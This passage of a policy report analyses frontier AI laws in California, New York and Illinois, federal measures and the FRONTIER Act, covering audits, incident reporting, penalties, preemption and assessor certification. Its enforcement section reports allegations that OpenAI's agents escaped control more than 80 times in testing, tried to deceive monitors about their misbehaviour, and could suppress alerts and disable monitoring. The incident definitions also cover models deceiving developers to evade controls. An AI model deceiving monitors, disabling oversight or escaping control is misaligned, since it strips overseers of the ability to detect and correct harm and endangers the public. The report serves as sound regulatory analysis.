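The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the rules. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. In the terms ARI used for its federal proposal, the audit checks compliance but not adequacy, since the recommendations concern how to follow the rules better.

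The audit provisions don't require the auditor to test a model. The bill gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, but "materials" more naturally means documents. An auditor might argue that it cannot confirm a published test result without repeating the test, and Marlow could reply that its logs are enough to show it ran the tests it promised. Marlow could also make the auditor read the documents on Marlow's premises and forbid copying or note-taking, if it did so to protect trade secrets or security.

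The bill defines an auditor's independence mainly in financial terms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Marlow could not hire an auditor that owned its shares. It could probably rehire the same auditor every year, even if Marlow's fees made up most of that auditor's income, because the bill expressly allows payment and does not limit how much an auditor may rely on one client. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter because it bars outside evaluators from depending financially on the company.

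An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The audit provisions mention no exam, licence or accreditation. As with the EU's Code, the developer initially decides who is qualified.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either office asks to see the report, the developer can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, so the auditor may see more than the state.

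Most of the Act applies from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a year, developers must summarise for Illinois the assessments made under their frameworks, although Illinois does not yet require them to have a framework. Large developers should already have one because California requires it.

### Reporting incidents and protecting employees

The states require faster reports than their definitions first suggest they need, because a "critical safety incident" is a rare event. It means one of four things:

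- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The fourth does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour. If thieves copied Marlow's weights and nobody was hurt, Marlow would have to report the theft within five days under the EU's Code, but probably not at all under SB 53.

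California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, but that period can start earlier, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Illinois uses the same test, and Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) confirm that the law as signed sets a 72-hour deadline. New York's office may pass reports to other parts of government, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

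The public cannot obtain these reports through open-records requests in any of the three states. Each state must instead publish anonymised totals every year, California from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. In December 2026, the public therefore had no official count of the incidents developers had reported to California.

Because the reports are confidential and most testing is internal, employees may be the only people who can reveal that a company skipped a test. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. A large developer must also let them report anonymously within the company and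 update them monthly on its investigation.

If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. This protection is strong but covers few employees. An engineer who learned of a skipped test but had no safety role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection for anyone.

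### How large are the penalties?

California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is

$$\frac{\$1\text{ million}}{\$500\text{ million}} = 0.2\%$$

of a year's revenue. For Marlow, whose €20 billion turnover is worth more than $20 billion, the maximum is below 0.005%, or less than half an hour's revenue.

Penalties can add up because they apply per violation, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. Suppose Marlow commits in its framework to running three tests before each release, then releases four models in 2028 without running any of the tests. A court could count one violation for ignoring the framework, four for the releases, or twelve for the skipped tests.

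| What counts as a violation | Number | California | New York and Illinois, each | All three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Each release | 4 | $4 million | $10 million | $24 million |
| Each skipped test | 12 | $12 million | $34 million | $80 million |

These figures assume the maximum penalty for every violation, although California and New York tie the amount to severity. They also treat every violation after the first as "subsequent". If that term covers only violations after a court has penalised the company, the New York total would be lower. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, but the Assembly's text allows $3 million for each one after the first.

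Even $80 million would be no more than 0.4% of Marlow's revenue, while the AI Act allows a fine of 3%. New York's office can also charge $1,000 a day for failing to file the required statement, which comes to $365,000 a year. A large developer could treat fines of this size as a business expense, and might worry more about the publicity and disclosures that come with a lawsuit.

### The stricter bills that failed

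In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to be able to shut the model down and to hire an independent auditor every year. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, that would have been $100 million.

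Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. Wiener replied that the veto left powerful companies without binding restrictions, and that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public.

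Newsom's objection about size applies equally to SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and which he signed a year later. SB 53's lighter duties probably explain his change of position better. The California Governor's Office presented the law as protecting the public while helping the industry to innovate in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

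New York also dropped the strictest parts of its bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState. IAPP reports that the maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amended text has no ban on release, and its maximum penalties are a tenth of the original ones.

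### What have the states enforced?

California had apparently announced no fine or settlement under SB 53 by 4 December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. The first public allegation came in February. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly violating SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group could not seek a penalty in court because SB 53 gives that power only to the attorney general.

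The breach of Hugging Face in July brought a much stronger response. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

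On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were the company's own reports and do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

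The state accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. It makes no claim under SB 53. That is not very surprising, because the breach of Hugging Face would count as a critical safety incident only if it fit one of that law's four definitions. Three of them require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe on the scale the law describes, and press accounts of the breach report none of these.

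The state has a better chance with the fourth definition, deceiving the developer. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. To use SB 53, he would still have to show that this conduct materially increased catastrophic risk and that OpenAI failed to report it in time. He could instead try to prove that OpenAI broke its framework or made misleading statements about it.

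The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion, though a court might well reject that count.

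In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests a judge could order better monitoring of AI agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that fuller account. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It denies stonewalling the attorney general and says it has briefed his office several times. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

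California could lose a lot of investment if it drove AI companies away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That could make officials cautious about penalties, but the attorney general still sued OpenAI.

Other states have acted without a frontier AI law of their own in force. Iowa's attorney general leads a coalition of 15 states, including Texas and Utah, seeking information from OpenAI about the breach, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Myrow adds that the states have demanded that the company preserve its records. At least eight states had sued OpenAI by November over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and other users, but those cases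 do not concern the escaped agents.

Florida has asked for more than any of the three frontier laws would provide. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sought a temporary court order that would bar OpenAI from developing frontier models unless an outside party oversees the work. By comparison, Illinois's auditor will only check once a year whether a developer has followed the rules.

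## What has the US federal government required or proposed?

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models, publish a safety framework or accept an audit. But two presidents had used laws written for other purposes to impose binding duties. In 2023 President Biden used a Cold War statute to demand red-teaming results, and in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to one of Anthropic's models. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and license some of the assessors. It would also override much state law on frontier AI, and one of its two main authors is rewriting that part.

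### Red-team reports under the Defense Production Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, powerful models with potential military or other dangerous uses. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that California, New York and Illinois later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

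The order required companies to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and how the models had performed in red-teaming, but it did not directly require them to do any red-teaming. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Someone who wilfully refuses to provide that information can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year, and the threat of prison would have mattered more to a frontier developer than the fine.

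In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had started using the Defense Production Act to obtain test results. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter whether they were training a covered model or planned to within six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau never finalised the rule. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, which he could do without Congress.

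### Export controls against Fable 5

The next binding measure came much more abruptly, on 12 June 2026, when the administration prohibited Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its model Fable 5. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model of the same class with exceptional hacking abilities, and officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI had begun to take them seriously. As Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something*, the prohibition effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. A company that serves millions of people online can't easily verify the nationality of every user.

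Export law can apply inside the United States because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. It is less clear whether the law covers access to a chatbot. A person using Fable 5 online receives its answers but not its weights, so Anthropic could have argued that it wasn't exporting anything the law controls. Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, calls the government's legal authority potentially questionable and says the company received no due process. Such a decision is also hard to challenge because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review of government agencies.

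The restriction did not keep this line of models off the market for long. Anthropic released an updated version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac. But the episode showed that the government could stop a release within days, without a published standard for what would make a model too dangerous or how the developer could fix it.

### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

The administration's plan for testing models is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for the National Security Agency to lead a programme to evaluate models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. Bullock notes that senior officials had considered mandatory licensing modelled on drug approval. Developers can legally refuse to take part in the NSA programme, although after Fable 5 they might worry about how the government would respond.

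On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable. In the terms used earlier, it is a published promise. It is more specific about who should check on a company than the 2023 commitments were, but it gives no court or agency the power to punish a company that never hires an auditor.

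### What can the Federal Trade Commission do?

A company that signs the Accord and then falsely claims to have an auditor could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. As of 4 December, the FTC had not announced a case from the inquiry.

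The FTC Act bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A developer might violate this ban if it neglected obvious precautions and its agent then broke into a system and exposed people's personal data. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, so the inquiry could reveal information about red-teaming that companies have kept private.

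The FTC has little power to punish a first violation. Under the general ban, it must normally obtain an order against a company before it can seek a penalty of just over $50,000 for each breach of that order. But the order can be demanding. In data-security cases, the FTC has often required companies to undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer is probably the closest that existing federal law could come to a compulsory audit.

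### Whom would the FRONTIER Act cover?

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, counting money over the previous 36 months and including affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
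| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have an annual audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

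Because of its spending test, the federal bill classes as "large" some companies that are too small to be fined under SB 53. Tarn, with its turnover of €100 million a year, would be one of them if it raised $3 billion from investors and spent it on a frontier model. A start-up that spent the same amount but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because a company has to meet both tests.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises this because the Under Secretary could not extend the law to equally dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

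The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 leaves the quality of a framework largely to the company, and Bullock says that xAI, for example, satisfies the law with a bare-bones document.

The bill never directly requires a company to red-team a model. It mentions red-teaming only in the section on state law, in a list of things states could no longer make developers disclose. The Under Secretary might require red-teaming through the minimum standards for frameworks, and a licensed assessor might insist on it.

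### Who could audit, and who would approve the auditors?

The annual audit for large developers closely follows the one in Illinois. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. It would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence, and the developer would choose and pay it. The auditor would have somewhat broader access than under Illinois's engrossed bill, covering staff and systems as well as records. This would give it a better argument for repeating a test if it wanted to, though it would not have to.

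Bullock expects unsupervised auditors to compete for business by going easy on their clients. His argument is about Illinois, where nobody sets detailed standards for auditors, but it also applies to the federal bill's ordinary audit, because the licensing rules cover only the second kind of check.

That second check, for very large developers, is more ambitious. Each would hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether the framework and the company's governance and safeguards were adequate. ARI wanted the government to keep responsibility for that judgement.

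An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The bill would license organisations and does not require individual testers to hold a certificate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

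At least every six months, an IVO would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier finding of adequate protection, the IVO would have to report this within seven days.

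The standard itself is open to dispute. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose Marlow's next model had a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and would bring $20 billion in benefits. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is

$$0.05 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$5\text{ billion}$$

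so the model would pass, with $15 billion to spare. An assessor could reasonably refuse to treat a disaster as something that profits can offset, but the definition makes that position harder to defend. It also asks safety specialists to forecast a product's economic benefits, which is not obviously something they are good at.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that licensed private organisations would use the industry's specialists, while Commerce would set the criteria and intervene only in an emergency. Bullock's defence is more about government capacity. He thinks the federal government may soon need to regulate AI seriously and should start building the expertise now because doing so takes years.

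The system would start slowly. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first organisation able to do the work got its licence on 1 January 2028, Marlow would have until 1 January 2029 to hire a licensed organisation. The duty to hire one would never begin if no qualified organisation applied, which is a serious possibility given the shortage of assessors.

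### Incident reports and emergency orders

The bill's incident rules are broader than the states'. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill does not define. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if people were in imminent danger. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have qualified. OpenAI reported 80-odd losses of control to California, so this category alone could produce many reports.

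The bill would require the Under Secretary to review every developer's report, but it includes no general power, like the European Commission's, to demand further documents. For very large developers, the Under Secretary could order an additional assessment and see the evidence behind it. For other developers, officials would depend heavily on what the company chose to include in its report.

If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or use inside the company. The first order would be provisional. It would last up to 45 days and could take effect without warning if there was no time to give any. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the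 current facts.

These procedures would have given Anthropic some of what it lacked in June: written reasons, a deadline, a hearing and a description of any changes that would resolve the problem. The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A future president could try to avoid the section by citing another ground, such as keeping a useful technology from China. Courts would then have to decide the real ground.

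### The penalties

Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. If Marlow went 100 days without hiring an auditor, it could owe $100 million. In California, the same 100 days might count as a single violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. A full year without an auditor could lead to fines of up to $365 million. That is less than 2% of Marlow's revenue, so the EU's 3% cap for models would still allow a larger fine.

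Defying an emergency order would cost far more, up to $10 million a day or $900 million over 90 days. People who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill is less clear about what would happen to a very large developer that hired an IVO, cooperated with it and then ignored its advice. It penalises a company for failing to respond to the recommendations, but contains no express duty to carry them out. The Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory, so they might create such a duty. Bullock found a similar weakness in an earlier draft and doubted that courts would let an agency fix it by interpreting its own powers generously.

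The bill also lacks whistleblower protection. An employee could confidentially report an incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not stop the company from firing someone it suspected of reporting.

### Which state laws would it displace?

The bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. A court would probably reject a state's argument that a duty already on its books is not "new", because the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and because that reading would leave the bill's main targets in force.

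States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. States could also protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three preempted areas.

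The bill's clause displacing state law has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. For up to a year, California might therefore be unable to enforce its own framework requirement while the federal one did not yet apply, a gap the sponsors may not have intended. A company would probably leave its existing framework online, but it could weaken or ignore it with little legal risk.

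### From the Great American AI Act to Trahan's rewrite

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published for comment on 4 June. The draft also covered education, jobs, research and cybersecurity. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required them to hire licensed auditors every six months.

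Its preemption clause was wider than the FRONTIER Act's but would have lasted only three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no expiry date. During those three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the clause would apply to a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content. Both laws would probably survive under the FRONTIER Act because neither is mainly about catastrophe.

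The June draft of the federal bill is easy to confuse with the version introduced. On 1 December Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised the bill's three-year freeze on state laws, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) repeats the three-year figure, which comes from the June draft. Fiefia's objection is stronger against the bill as introduced, because it would bind states until Congress changed the law.

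The draft was split up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a secondary referral to Science, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. Saxena reports that Obernolte, speaking at a broadband industry conference that month, said he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a recombined package.

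On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That would close the gap left when developers ignore recommendations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she would also add audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so the bill formally before the House was still the July version.

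### The Senate bills and a charter proposal

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the Department of Energy in charge of a testing programme. The programme would include red-teaming by people with skills and resources comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced model. Deployment includes publishing an open-source system, according to the text reproduced by congress.wiki.

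The bill sets no pass mark, so a model could do badly and still reach the market. But a developer that deployed one without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, which is the most a court could impose for a day of an ordinary violation under the FRONTIER Act. At that minimum rate, after about four months Tarn would owe more than its annual turnover.

A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner has lower penalties, up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 30-day violation would carry a penalty of up to $7.5 million, compared with up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and at least $30 million under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Congress had enacted none of the three by 4 December.

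Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has outlined a plan that would require AI companies to have a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and the government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release. The approvals could easily become political because 535 legislators would be voting on individual companies, and the plan looks less likely to pass than any of the bills.

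### One national standard, or a federal minimum?

The dispute over state AI laws predates the FRONTIER Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

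In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state statutes like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) responded that the FTC has no power to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges to it from xAI and the Justice Department. An act of Congress overriding state laws would avoid most of the doubts about authority.

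Supporters of a single standard say that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one product. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a patchwork of state laws could put America behind China. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that what matters is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach", and that preemption is not a goal in itself. He argued that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most.

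The association also claims that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions.

The case for a uniform standard is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. Schruers's examples were conflicting laws on age verification and different definitions of AI products, which the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave in place. The three frontier laws share much of their text. Marlow could publish one framework for all of them, use New York's incident deadlines everywhere and hire one auditor for Illinois. The laws do not cover small businesses unless they train enormous models. The better argument for uniformity is that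 many more states could legislate, and the next law might not follow the same template.

Opponents think Congress is too slow to be the only legislature that can respond. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called restricting states "a generational mistake" and described state lawmakers as a backstop when Congress has stalled. Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, rejected any attempt to stop states from protecting workers. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government, but wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act divides authority in roughly that way.

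EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, proposes that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them. A strong enough federal law could then serve as a common standard, and under the ordinary rule it would prevail over any state law that directly conflicted with it. Trahan's outline takes a similar approach by making federal law a minimum.

With a federal minimum, someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, and a state sets 48 hours but counts only incidents that injure someone. The state's rule requires faster reporting but covers fewer incidents. Companies would sue over cases like this, and in the meantime might have to comply with both laws.

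Bullock's middle position seems the most persuasive. He opposed the June draft because its preemption reached far beyond frontier safety, but said that trading the state rules on audits, transparency and incidents for strong federal versions would be "a very reasonable compromise". The July bill comes close to that trade. Its weaknesses are the missing year, the lack of whistleblower protection and the permanent transfer of state powers to a new office that might enforce little.

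### Prospects after the November elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then dies and has to be reintroduced. With Trahan's text unfinished in late November and no support from Obernolte, the July version had little chance of becoming law in the remaining weeks.

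Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, thinks Democrats might now demand stronger safeguards instead of accepting the concessions they made in 2026. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats would be up to 31 votes short of overriding him in the House and 11 short in the Senate. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with letting every state add to the federal rules.

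Some Republicans, including Hawley, want federal safety rules, and a new House caucus on AI safety has a Republican among its three co-chairs. The developers might also accept more regulation than they once did. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over Illinois's law, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane has described matching state laws as "reverse federalism", a way of creating a national standard before Congress acts. The companies would resist a bill less if it were built from rules they already follow, but such a bill might not change much.

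Democrats disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

The states may act before the federal government. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Iowa's office leads the 15-state inquiry into OpenAI, so a new attorney general will soon decide how hard to pursue it. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, which would require published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

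## Must red-teamers be certified?

Neither the AI Act nor any US state law on frontier AI requires developers to use a certified person or an accredited body to red-team a model. Where the laws call for outside expertise, they describe it in general terms and mostly leave developers to decide who qualifies. In September 2026 California enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a state designation for expert assessors and a register for auditors, but neither requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor.

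| Regime | Who tests or audits | Qualification required |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | The developer's staff or outsiders | None specified |
| AI Act, the Commission's own evaluations (in force) | AI Office staff or appointed experts | Expertise and independence |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | "Adequately qualified", as the developer judges |
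| SB 53 (in force) and the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Whoever the developer chooses | None specified |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | An outside compliance auditor | "Demonstrated competence" |
| California's SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | A designated organisation, if a developer wants one | State designation |
| California's AB 1405 (from January 2029) | Anyone who sells certain compliance audits | Registration |
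| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An outside organisation, for very large developers | Federal licence |

The FRONTIER Act's licensing scheme comes closest to a certification requirement, though it would not expressly require red-teaming. OpenAI proposed something similar in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law, under which the most capable developers would undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reproduces the blueprint and criticises it line by line.

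### How does California designate an assessor?

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). It sets no date for designating the first one.

An applicant must submit evidence of its competence and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess a model's risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Because the agency only has to "consider" these points, it could set a demanding practical exam or accept CVs as proof of competence. The criteria refer to models "in operation", so the agency will have to work out how they apply to red-teaming before release.

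An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The law's test of independence mentions operational and management dependence but not financial dependence, which the EU's Code rules out. For financial relationships, the test requires only that they not affect the IVO's judgement. A firm that earned 80% of its income from Marlow might therefore still qualify.

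The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover failure to follow standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. Each IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance that bear on its independence.

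The scheme is optional for developers. An assessment mostly gives a developer credibility, plus some help in court. If someone sues Marlow over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could see a good report and still find that Marlow had been careless.

### What must an AI auditor disclose?

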